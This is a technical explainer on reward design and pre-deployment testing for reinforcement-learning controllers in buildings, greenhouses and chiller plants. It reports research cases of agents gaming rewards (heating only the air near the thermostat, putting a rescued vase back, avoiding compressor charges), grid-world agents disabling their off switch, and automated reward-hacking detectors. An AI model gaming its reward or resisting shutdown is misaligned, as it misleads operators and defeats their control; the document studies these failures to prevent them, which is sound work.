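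Restarting a compressor soon after it stops, before the refrigerant pressures have equalised, strains it more than starting it after a long rest. High load or a hot motor adds to the strain. The flat charge of €0.0133 per start has a surcharge for quick restarts but does not account for load or motor temperature. It also does not cover running hours, so an agent can avoid the charge by never switching the compressor off.

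Ahmed and colleagues inferred the built-in controller's starts from its power use, treating anything above 50 watts as running, but counted the agents' starts from their commands. A designer comparing controllers should count starts from measured power for all of them, and record the motor's temperature and load at each start. If the manufacturer can say which starts do the most damage, the designer can then penalize those more heavily in the reward.

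## Penalising side effects that nobody listed

A designer can penalise compressor starts only after thinking of them, and the same is true of every other penalty and limit described so far. *Social Impact*, a textbook section on the risks of reinforcement learning, points out that even a delivery robot can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to specify them all for each task. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed penalties that need no list of harms. These reduce the agent's reward when it changes its surroundings, and especially when it makes later tasks impossible.

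Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as

$$\text{total reward} = r - \beta\, d(s; s')$$

where $r$ is the ordinary task reward and $s$ is the state that the agent has brought about. The *comparison state* $s'$ is what the surroundings would have been like otherwise, for example if the agent had done nothing. The function $d$ measures how far $s$ departs from $s'$, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the task reward has to outweigh the penalty for breaking them. It can cross a room without breaking a vase, so the penalty only has to outweigh the few seconds it saves by walking through it.

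### The water tank

Suppose a tank holds 100 units of water and a crop needs 20. The agent earns 10 points for watering the crop, and the reward doesn't include a term for water use. Pouring out 60 units earns the same 10 points as pouring out 20, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

The designer then adds an *auxiliary goal*, such as drawing 50 units later to cool the greenhouse on a hot day. The program scores 1 if the agent could still achieve this goal and 0 if it could not. The agent does not have to pursue it.

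| Water used | Water left | Could the tank supply 50 later? | Loss compared with using none | Reward with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | Yes (1) | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 40 | No (0) | 1 | 9 |

Any $\beta$ above zero makes 20 units the better choice, although nobody put a price on water.

A single goal gives only partial protection. Using 50 units also leaves the goal reachable, so the agent could waste 30 units without penalty. Once the tank is below 50, the goal is already lost, and using the rest adds no further penalty. Ten goals that need 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 units work better. Using 20 units then rules out two of the ten, using 50 rules out five, and using 60 rules out six. If $d$ is the fraction of goals lost, the penalties are $0.2\beta$, $0.5\beta$ and $0.6\beta$, so the agent uses 20. But if $\beta$ is above 50, the penalty for even the necessary 20 units exceeds 10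 points, and the agent lets the crop die.

The example depends on the water being hard to replace. If the mains refill the tank overnight, every goal soon becomes reachable again and the penalty almost disappears, even though the grower pays for the water. Wasting grid electricity would also bring little or no penalty, because it doesn't limit what the building can do afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can count the time it takes to reach a state but not the cost, so an impact penalty can't replace the resource term.

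### Relative reachability

Relative reachability applies the same idea to every possible state of the surroundings. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away scores 0.90 and an unreachable state scores 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the score is simply the probability of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set $S$ of all states:

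$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\bigr)$$

For each state, the program calculates how much less reachable it is from the actual state than from the comparison state, counting any gain as zero. The penalty is the average over all states. If the tank cannot be refilled and water is measured in whole units, a full tank can reach 101 levels, from 100 down to 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, using 20 units puts 20 of those levels out of reach, so the penalty is $20/101 = 0.20$. Using 60 units gives a penalty of 0.59.

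Some earlier methods penalised an agent only for being unable to return to its starting state, so breaking one vase counted as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues compared this measure with relative reachability in a grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer one pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent restore the starting state, so the older measure penalised both equally and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer route, because a box stuck in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

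The researchers tuned $\beta$ using information that a designer who doesn't know what the side effects are would not have. For each penalty in each grid world, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on the true objective, which the agent never saw.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best return the agent could get on auxiliary reward $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then devoted itself to that goal. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing for one step. The agent trains on

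$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal. The denominator is the agent's total ability to achieve those goals if it does nothing, so the units of the auxiliary rewards cancel. For the tank with ten goals, the fraction is 2/10 after using 20 units and 6/10 after using 60.

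The scaling also makes it possible to tell when the penalty is too strong. In the test worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent could not achieve any auxiliary goal. The fraction was therefore 1, so finishing the task was worth $1 - \lambda$, and the agents never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1.

Unlike relative reachability, this penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent about to be shut down can increase its ability to do almost anything by disabling the off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, adds that preserving attainability discourages an agent from amassing power. But penalising gains also discourages improvements. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid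 Negative Side Effects*, imagine a chemical plant whose agent discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide. An impact penalty would discourage the agent from using it.

### What to compare with

Using the agent's starting state as the comparison state works if nothing else changes the environment. Otherwise, the penalty can give the agent a reason to block changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state would have become unreachable once the customer ate it. In a greenhouse, an agent might shut the drain valve when staff empty a rainwater tank to clean it.

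Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this comparison can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the comparison state, so the agent keeps being penalised while the vase is intact. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Agents with relative reachability didn't do this when the measure ignored both delay and gains, because they could still put the vase back and so had lost nothing.

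This problem should be milder for a heating controller that earns comfort reward at every step, because it would lose that reward for every hour it let the building go cold again.

Turner and colleagues proposed comparing the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step. The agent is then penalised only once for each change, and undoing the change does not cancel the penalty. They tested the three comparison states in five grid worlds, along with a version of relative reachability that used inaction from the start.

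| Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, starting state | AUP, inaction from the start | AUP, inaction from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Disabling the off switch | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
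| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

AUP stands for attainable utility preservation. The agents with penalties in this table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with their comparison state and a penalty on gains, so the table is better evidence of the effect of those two choices than of which measure is better.

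The last-step comparison has a weakness that did not show up in these worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs a penalty for this when it opens the door. From then on, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so it gains nothing by closing the door. A greenhouse agent that opened a vent to release moisture would likewise have no incentive to close it before a frost.

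Their 2018 experiments favoured the last-step comparison, but in this later paper they recommend comparing with inaction from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. This brings back the risk that the agent will undo useful work. One proposed fix is to keep rewarding the agent while its task stays done, but Lindner and colleagues object that this would give it a reason to resist being switched off. They consider the choice of comparison state unsolved.

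### When doing nothing wrecks the plant

All of these worlds have an action that safely does nothing, but a drone with its motors off falls, and a boiler house with its burners off may freeze. It can also be unclear which command does nothing, since a command of zero in the sbsim simulator still calls for hot water.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a freezing night normal heating leaves 90% of later goals achievable, heating with the emergency fuel reserve leaves 60%, and turning everything off bursts the pipes and leaves 10%.

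| Tonight's action | Later goals still achievable | Change compared with doing nothing | Loss compared with the existing controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat normally | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Burn the emergency reserve | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Turn everything off | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

If the penalty counts all change compared with doing nothing, normal heating incurs the largest penalty and bursting the pipes incurs none. The scaling in attainable utility preservation makes this worse, because it divides by the 0.1 that remains after doing nothing, which raises the penalties to $8\lambda$ and $5\lambda$. Counting only losses does not help much. Both ways of heating are better than frozen pipes, so neither incurs a penalty, even the one that burns the emergency reserve. Krakovna and colleagues noted the same problem in 2018 with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing means a crash, so an agent that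 spills coffee in the car incurs no penalty.

Using the existing controller as the baseline ranks the three actions correctly, assuming that controller heats normally. The agent may act quite differently from the existing controller as long as the building can still do as much afterwards, so this method differs from keeping the agent's policy close to a reference policy. For a drone, the baseline could be an autopilot that hovers.

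Researchers disagree about what the baseline for comparison should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent safe behaviour, while Krakovna and colleagues want what happens by default, even if that is bad, so that the agent is not penalised for harm it did not cause. In a plant that already has a competent controller, the two views lead to much the same baseline, since that controller would be running if nobody had installed the agent.

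The old controller's behaviour becomes the standard, though. Suppose it used to pour 60 units of water on the crop. The comparison tank then holds 40 units and can't supply the 50 needed for cooling, so an agent that also pours 60 incurs no penalty. An agent that pours only 20 makes the cooling goal achievable again, and attainable utility preservation penalises that change. If the penalty counts only losses, the two agents are tied again, with no penalty for either. A penalty on losses therefore looks safer here, but the reward still needs a term that penalises water use.

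### Choosing auxiliary goals

Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary rewards at random, normally using 30, and found that five were enough in the world with the crate. They argue that these rewards need not resemble the goal the designer forgot, because an action that damages one goal tends to damage many others. In a greenhouse, for example, a broken pump interferes with most goals a grower might have.

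Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried this in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The agent builds or removes patterns of living cells on a grid, and can easily wreck nearby green patterns that don't affect its reward. A neural network compressed pictures of the game into one number, and the only auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The researchers compared this agent with one trained by PPO on the task reward alone.

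| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Build among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

An agent trained with a cruder penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects in the second and third tasks than one trained with attainable utility preservation, but it earned less reward. In the last task, where the grid kept changing by itself, it usually earned no reward.

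The agent did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one. This surprised the team, who had seen the reverse in the small worlds. Nobody has a good rule for choosing how many auxiliary goals to use.

Random goals are also an odd choice when a plant's operators already know many things they might want later. A designer could write some down: every room can return to 21 °C within two hours, the tank can supply 50 units, and each pump can start. This is still a list, but it requires less foresight, because "each pump can start" covers many ways of ruining a pump that the designer would never have thought to forbid. These goals cover nothing outside the plant, so they would not stop the greenhouse lamps from keeping the neighbours awake.

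The wrong measure of impact can also make things worse. In another version of their chemical-plant example, Lindner and colleagues penalise the total mass of waste. The agent may then choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Increasing the penalty doesn't fix this unless it becomes large enough to make the agent shut the plant down.

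### Slow effects and computing costs

A comparison one step ahead misses harm that takes longer to appear. Turner and colleagues use an off switch to show how large the error can be. Suppose the agent's only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, for 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.996, so that staying on forever is worth $1/(1-0.996) = 250$ points. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing in the first, it can still disable the switch in the second, so the value it can attain falls only to 249. Disabling the switch immediately is therefore penalised for a change of 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250.

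The remedy is to simulate further ahead. The program runs one simulation from the agent's action and one from the comparison action, has the agent do nothing afterwards in both, and compares the results. Nine steps were enough in the grid worlds. With five-minute steps, checking whether a pipe will freeze in the next 12 hours takes 144 steps, and checking for motor wear takes months of simulated time. The simulator also has to model the harm. Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent does nothing afterwards, because an agent that jumps could not then plan its landing. In a plant, the baseline controller could take over in both simulations instead.

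Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. Dividing each of GreenLight-Gym's 28 state variables into only ten levels gives $10^{28}$ states and $10^{56}$ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a representative selection of states instead. Attainable utility preservation takes much less computation because it requires only one learned value function per auxiliary goal. In SafeLife, training with one auxiliary goal took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 hours for PPO.

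The designer also has to find a workable penalty weight, $\lambda$. Suppose careful work earns 10 points with an impact of 0.2, careless work earns 11 with an impact of 0.3, and doing nothing earns 0 with no impact. The agent works carefully only if $\lambda$ is between 10 and 50. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering $\lambda$ until the agent does its job. However, lowering it from 60 to 6 in one step would turn an idle agent into a careless one, a risk that Lindner and colleagues point out. The penalty also gives little protection during training, when the agent has yet to learn what to avoid.

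### Little evidence beyond grid worlds and games

Almost all the evidence for both measures comes from grid worlds and SafeLife. There seems to be no published test of either on a robot, a building or any other system under continuous control, even from 2025 or 2026. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) said that both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments, and the SafeLife results partly addressed this. Lindner and colleagues wrote that designing a safe comparison for continuous control is an open problem, which researchers must solve before using these penalties there. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still cites papers from 2017 to 2020 as examples of the side-effects literature, which suggests that the central ideas have changed little since.

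For now, a plant designer might benefit more from calculating these measures than from training on them. In the tank example, a program could report each day which later uses of water the agent had ruled out but the old controller had left possible. An operator could then decide whether the loss mattered and, if so, add a penalty or a limit for it.

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the agent learns its penalty from people. It groups similar situations, asks a person about those where it has most to learn, and chooses a form of question that balances the information gained against the person's effort. The person might approve an action, correct it, or say how bad it is. In one example, breaking a vase is mild on carpet but severe on a hard floor. A classifier then predicts the severity in situations nobody has judged, and the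 predictions become penalties of 0, 5 or 10.

The method would suit Luo and colleagues' chiller plants, whose managers found it easier to recognise a broken rule than to list the rules. It also distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones, which a general impact penalty does not. But Anand and Saisubramanian tested it only in four simulated settings, and they assume that people answer immediately and correctly. They also define side effects as immediate, so the method would miss delayed damage, such as a pump wearing out the following year.

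## Testing the reward and the trained controller before use

A designer can catch many faults in a reward before the agent controls any equipment. Some tests need only the reward formula and a few invented days of operation, so the designer can run them before training. Others examine what the trained agent does and why.

### Scoring four invented days

A designer can extend Osei's comparison of honest and cheating policies to several kinds of day and check whether the reward ranks the days as a facility manager would. Managers find it hard to score a day's heating, but they can usually say which of two days went better.

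In this invented example of a winter day in an office, the reward subtracts one point for each euro spent on energy and $k$ points for each degree-hour (one hour at one degree too cold). The manager's ranking runs from best at the top to worst.

| Day | Energy cost | Degree-hours at the thermostat | Degree-hours across the rooms | Reward, k = 0.5 | Reward, k = 2 | Reward, k = 2, sensors in every room |
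|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: heats as needed | €40 | 0 | 0 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Wasteful: heats and cools at once | €70 | 0 | 0 | −70 | −70 | −70 |
| Cheating: warms only the air near the thermostat | €20 | 0 | 45 | −20 | −20 | −110 |
| Lazy: leaves everything off | €0 | 60 | 60 | −30 | −120 | −120 |

With $k = 0.5$, the lazy day scores higher than the ideal day. Raising $k$ to 2 corrects this, but no value of $k$ lowers the cheating day's score, because the thermostat records no discomfort on that day. The reward ranks all four days in the manager's order only when it uses the extra sensors.

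The designer should run these days through the actual reward program, because a spreadsheet copy would not show a sign error or a mix-up of units in the code. The test should also use the agent's discount factor. Suppose heating an office overnight brings a penalty of 10 points now, while leaving it cold brings a discomfort penalty of 20 points 100 steps later. Heating has the smaller penalty before discounting, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the later penalty counts for only 7.3 points, so the agent leaves the heating off.

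### Eight checks from self-driving research

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known use of such comparisons. It reviews 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, works out the rewards of ten in detail, and proposes eight checks. The table lists the checks with examples from buildings.

| Check | What to look for | Example in a building |
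|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a method instead of a result | A bonus for closing the blinds |
| Wrong preferences | A worse outcome that scores higher | The lazy day outscoring the ideal one |
| Wrong risk tolerance | A gamble that scores higher than it should | Saving heat by risking a frozen coil |
| Learnable loophole | A bad habit that raises the trained agent's score | Warming only the thermostat |
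| Missing attribute | An outcome that the reward ignores | Stale air |
| Redundant attribute | One outcome counted twice | Charging for fan power and for the meter that includes it |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward adjusted until one algorithm behaved well | Weights tuned only with PPO |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the problem | No record of the step length or discount factor |

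Failing any of the first four tests means the reward has a fault, while a failure on the others is a warning to look more closely.

*Shaping* means adding rewards that guide the agent towards behaviour the designer expects to help. Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping. In one, a penalty for lane changes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them" and to keep any shaping reward separate from the true one.

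One study checked the preferences of ten driving rewards by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the rewards allowed the comparison, and seven gave the crash a higher score. The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, for example, gave one point per metre and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On an assumed 1 km route, the car that crashed scored 501 and the parked car scored 0.

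A successful drive scored 1,003, so an agent that could drive safely would still gain by doing so. The wrong ranking matters when the agent cannot be sure of arriving safely, for example on an icy road.

Trial and error is the normal way to design rewards. All eight driving teams that described their process had used it, as had 92% of 24 experts surveyed for Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. The lecture also reports that the best reward for one learning set-up can be worse than others in a different set-up. A designer who changes the algorithm should therefore repeat these tests even if the reward stays the same.

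### How much risk the reward accepts

Ranking single outcomes does not show how the reward treats a gamble between them. For that, Knox and colleagues calculate the probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Each $G$ is the total undiscounted reward for that outcome. If the real chance of arriving is above $p$, driving earns more on average than staying parked.

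In one of the papers, researchers trained a car to cross an intersection. The car lost 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and gained 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing took 4 seconds, or 20 steps.

| Outcome | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Waits until the 20-second limit | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
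| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

The break-even probability is

$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} = 0.835$$

Driving therefore scores better than waiting unless the car crashes on more than about one in six crossings. If a crossing is roughly 20 metres long, that rate is one collision every 0.11 km.

This reward was one of the two that had ranked the parked car above the crash. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by the researchers' rough estimate of that group's crash rate. These rewards were for research simulators, and one came from a racing video game, so the figures describe the crash rates the rewards would allow, not how often real cars crashed.

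The same equation gives the penalty needed for a chosen level of risk. If the designer would accept at most one crash in 100,000 crossings, a crash has to score about −180,000 instead of −10.1. A penalty that large can stop learning, because an untrained agent crashes often and so scores best by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The designer also has to check that the training software leaves the penalty unchanged. Some programs clip every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, which would make the penalty for a crash no larger than the reward for an arrival.

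A building designer can use the calculation for any rare, expensive failure. Suppose turning down the frost protection on a coil saves €3 a night and the reward subtracts €1,000 for a burst coil. The agent gains by turning it down as long as the coil bursts less than once in 334 nights. If a burst actually costs €20,000, the owner gains only if the coil bursts less than once in 6,668 nights.

### Logging the terms and the physical quantities

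After training the agent, the designer should test it, the existing controller and a minimum-action controller in the same simulated weather. The minimum-action controller is worth including because, in the sbsim office, it used less energy than the trained agent. The designer should score all three on the agent's reward and on physical measures such as kilowatt-hours and hours of discomfort.

The total reward can hide a bad trade-off between its terms. Suppose a heating agent's weekly score improves from −100 to −90 after more training. If the energy term went from −60 to −35 and the comfort term from −40 to −55, the agent has saved energy by leaving people colder. The program should save every term at every step, along with its weight and the readings used to compute it. If the reward includes shaping, a graph of the score with and without the shaping term will show whether the agent is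 earning more shaping reward while doing worse at the task.

Sensor readings also need checking. Luo and colleagues found readings that were stuck, jumped suddenly or had impossible values, and some that were in different units from the limits written for them. They turned the problems from their first site into a checklist, which made the second site much quicker to check.

The designer should then plot each actuator's use by hour, outdoor temperature and sunlight. A daily average can't show whether a lamp ran before dawn or at noon, or whether heating and cooling ran at the same time.

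The designer can remove one reward term, retrain, and compare the new controller's score and behaviour with the original's. This takes many runs, because training the same agent twice with different random numbers gives different results.

### An audit of greenhouse controllers

Bie and colleagues combined most of these tests in the GreenLight-Gym greenhouse simulator. They weighted the simulator's own reward at 70% and the sum of seven named components at 30%.

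| Component | What gains or loses points |
|---|---|
| Temperature comfort | Gains up to 0.1 near the target, falling to zero at 5 °C away |
| Temperature direction | Gains for venting when too warm or heating when too cold, loses for the reverse |
| CO₂ direction | Gains for dosing in daylight with the vents nearly closed, loses for dosing at night or with open vents |
| Humidity | Gains when the air's drying power is in a healthy range, with rewards or penalties for venting outside it |
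| Light | Gains for lamps on dull days, loses for lamps at night |
| Screen | Gains for shading in hot sun and insulating at night, loses for shading on dull days |
| Actuation proxy | Loses for heating, CO₂ and lamp commands, adjusted for the weather |

Several of these components reward a particular method, so the combined reward would probably fail the check for unsafe shaping. For example, the light component penalises using lamps at night, even if lighting the crop before dawn would be worthwhile. A designer could avoid this by logging the components without adding them to the reward.

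The greenhouse simulator's rule-based controller chose each action, and the agents could adjust that action only within a narrow band. This makes training safer but limits how much changing the reward can alter the agents' behaviour.

The main experiment had nine training runs of 500,000 steps, three for each of three set-ups. All nine beat the rule-based controller.

| Set-up | Score on the simulator's own reward |
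|---|---|
| Tomato, original reward | 168.82 ± 0.99 |
| Tomato, with components | 169.54 ± 0.78 |
| Cucumber, with components | 169.47 ± 0.42 |

The components raised the tomato score by 0.72, or 0.4%. With three runs per set-up, that is weak evidence of an improvement, but it suggests that the components did not lower the score.

Tests that removed one term at a time were even less conclusive. In shorter runs, the full set of terms scored 162.08. The score fell to 161.32 without the CO₂ term and 161.24 without the screen term, and rose to 162.64 without the humidity term. The reported standard deviations were about 2, larger than any of these differences. If that spread is typical of repeated runs, reliably detecting a one-point difference would take at least 60 runs of each version.

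Bie and colleagues also examined logs of actuator use. In two saved tomato policies, the components increased the gap between daytime and night-time CO₂ dosing, from 0.437 to 0.452 in one and from 0.378 to 0.464 in the other, on a scale where full dosing is 1. But in moderate sunlight, dosing rose in one policy and fell slightly in the other, so they do not claim to have found a stable pattern.

### Calibrating against greenhouse records

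An audit in a simulator is limited by the simulator's accuracy, so Bie and colleagues calibrated GreenLight against records from the second Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition in which teams ran real greenhouses. They replayed the logged actions in GreenLight with 24 sets of values for 12 physical parameters, such as the heat exchange through the roof, and kept the set that best reproduced the measured climate without making the temperature predictions much worse.

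On data held back from the search, the average error fell by 0.18 °C for temperature, 4.3 percentage points for relative humidity and 563 ppm for CO₂. These averages cover seven test cases, but only four are distinct, because three teams' records appear twice. Most of the CO₂ improvement comes from one team's greenhouse, where the error fell by 1,759 ppm, compared with 63 to 113 ppm for the other three. Temperature error rose slightly for one team and by 0.83 °C for another. Three of the chosen parameters ended at the edge of their permitted range, so they probably compensate for other errors in the model and don't describe the real equipment.

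The researchers also calculated the reward components from the greenhouse records. The temperature comfort score at first seemed to differ from the simulator's by about five points, because the simulator had added up 96 scores a day while the records gave one. Once both used the same scale, the gap was 0.07 to 0.10.

Scores calculated this way can be compared with what the greenhouses produced. Among six cucumber teams, those with higher combined scores tended to have higher yields (rank correlation 0.83), though with so few teams, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The correlation was weak for two kinds of tomato. Bie and colleagues use these results to decide which parts of the model to check next.

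### Summarising each actuator with a simple rule

Bie and colleagues then fitted a small decision tree to each actuator. A decision tree predicts an action from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether sunlight is above a certain level. Each prediction used at most four questions. The score $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the actuator's use that the tree reproduces, so 1 would be a perfect match.

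| Actuator | R², original reward | R², with components |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 0.734 | 0.762 |
| CO₂ | 0.753 | 0.764 |
| Thermal screen | 0.652 | 0.835 |
| Vents | 0.657 | 0.688 |
| Lamps | 0.631 | 0.838 |
| Blackout screen | 0.592 | 0.750 |

The components made the screens and lamps much easier to summarise in the default simulator, but not in the calibrated one, where the average was 0.943 with components and 0.945 without. Their small lead in score also disappeared there, at 89.39 with components and 89.53 without. The gain in clarity may therefore be due more to the default simulator than to the reward.

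A high $R^2$ shows that an agent follows a simple rule, but the rule may be a bad one, such as running the lamps every noon. The trees are more useful for finding behaviour that needs explaining. In the default simulator, the most important input for the lamps was wind speed, with or without the components, whereas a grower would expect daylight to matter most. Wind speed may matter only because it varies with the time of day or the season, but an engineer should check this before letting the agent control a greenhouse.

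The actuation proxy needs the same caution, because it adds up commands rather than measuring energy. Before its weather adjustments, it counts full heating as twice as much as full lamp use. At GreenLight-Gym's prices, however, full lamp use costs about three times as much as full heating. An agent could therefore improve its proxy score by switching from heating to lamps while raising the grower's bill.

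All training took place in simulation. Bie and colleagues present the audit as a check before deployment and "not as evidence of field-level yield improvement".

### Changing one action at a time

BCOOLER, the chiller agent that Luo and colleagues tested in working buildings, chose its settings by predicting the energy use of each option. Its early networks predicted energy use accurately on old records, but their predictions didn't depend on the settings, so the agent couldn't use them to choose between options. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict energy use well from the weather and cooling load alone.

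Luo and colleagues exposed it with tests that changed one action and held everything else fixed:

1. Take a recorded moment, for example one with the chillers set to 42 °F.
2. Change that setting by 0.5 °F and ask the network how the predicted energy use changes.
3. Compare the answer with the change that engineers expect.

The expected changes came from engineers' knowledge and from records of similar conditions. In one outdoor temperature range, for instance, two chillers used more power than one at a cooling load of 200 tons but less at 800 tons. A network that gave the same prediction for one chiller and two at both loads had not learned the effect of running a second chiller.

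The team eventually had a few dozen such relationships and too many individual tests to read. They combined them into one score:

$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \frac{|\text{predicted change} - \text{expected change}|}{\text{typical size of the change}}$$

The score is an average over all the test cases for each relationship, then over all the relationships, and lower is better. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new network.

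To improve the score, the team cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and used different inputs for different predictions. The network still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team then trained it only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data. Some changes increased ordinary prediction error, but the team accepted this because they wanted a network that responded properly to actions.

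These tests cover only relationships that engineers already know, and they need a network that predicts the results of actions. For a policy that outputs settings directly, a designer can instead change one input and check the response. For example, if the outdoor temperature drops by 5 °C and everything else stays the same, the heating should not go down.

### Comparing decisions with the existing controller

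BCOOLER could send recommendations to a plant before an operator switched to AI control, and the plant would not act on them until then. During such a period, staff can compare the agent's recommendations with the actions of the controller still running the plant, at no risk to the equipment.

Luo and colleagues regularly made such comparisons to check that the agent was working and to understand its strategy. They compared moments with similar weather, cooling load, supply temperature and number of running chillers. Among these matched moments, BCOOLER's colder condenser water was associated with lower total power. Without the matching, a cool week could have produced the same pattern.

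A disagreement between the agent and the old controller may come from a better strategy, a faulty sensor, or a needless limit like those the team found through such disagreements, so it doesn't show which controller is right. The designer can sort the disagreements by size and take the largest to an operator. Once the agent controls the plant, the designer can alternate days between it and the old controller, as in the BCOOLER trials, to test whether the agent's different choices save energy.

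### Automatic detection of gaming

People can't review all of an agent's behaviour, so researchers have tried to automate the search for bad policies. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that measure how differently an unknown policy and a trusted one choose actions. They rated each detector by the chance that it would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing scores 50%, and every detector they tried scored below 60% in at least one setting. This rating covers all alarm thresholds, so it doesn't give a single false-alarm rate. A detector of this kind could also flag an improvement, such as BCOOLER's colder condenser water, because it differs from what the old controller did.

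*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a system of six detectors that look for signs such as a score outside the normal range, an unusual sequence of actions, or a proxy reward that stops rising and falling with the true one. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and small test worlds, and judged that 21.3% involved reward hacking. The system detected 81.7% of those, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct.

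For every 1,000 episodes, these rates imply:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 213 episodes with gaming | 174 | 39 |
| 787 clean episodes | 48 | 739 |

About 6% of clean episodes therefore set off an alarm. That may be tolerable when a fifth of episodes involve gaming. If only 1% did, the same rates would give about 8 correct alarms and 60 false ones per 1,000 episodes, and operators might soon ignore the alarms. Shihab and colleagues estimate that, on their data, a stricter threshold would make 85–90% of alarms correct but catch only 65–70% of the gaming.

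Two of the six detectors compare the proxy with the true reward, so they need a measurement of the true objective. A building owner who can measure comfort continuously could put that measurement directly in the reward. The comparison is more useful when the true objective is too expensive to measure throughout training but can be measured in a short test, for example by surveying occupants.

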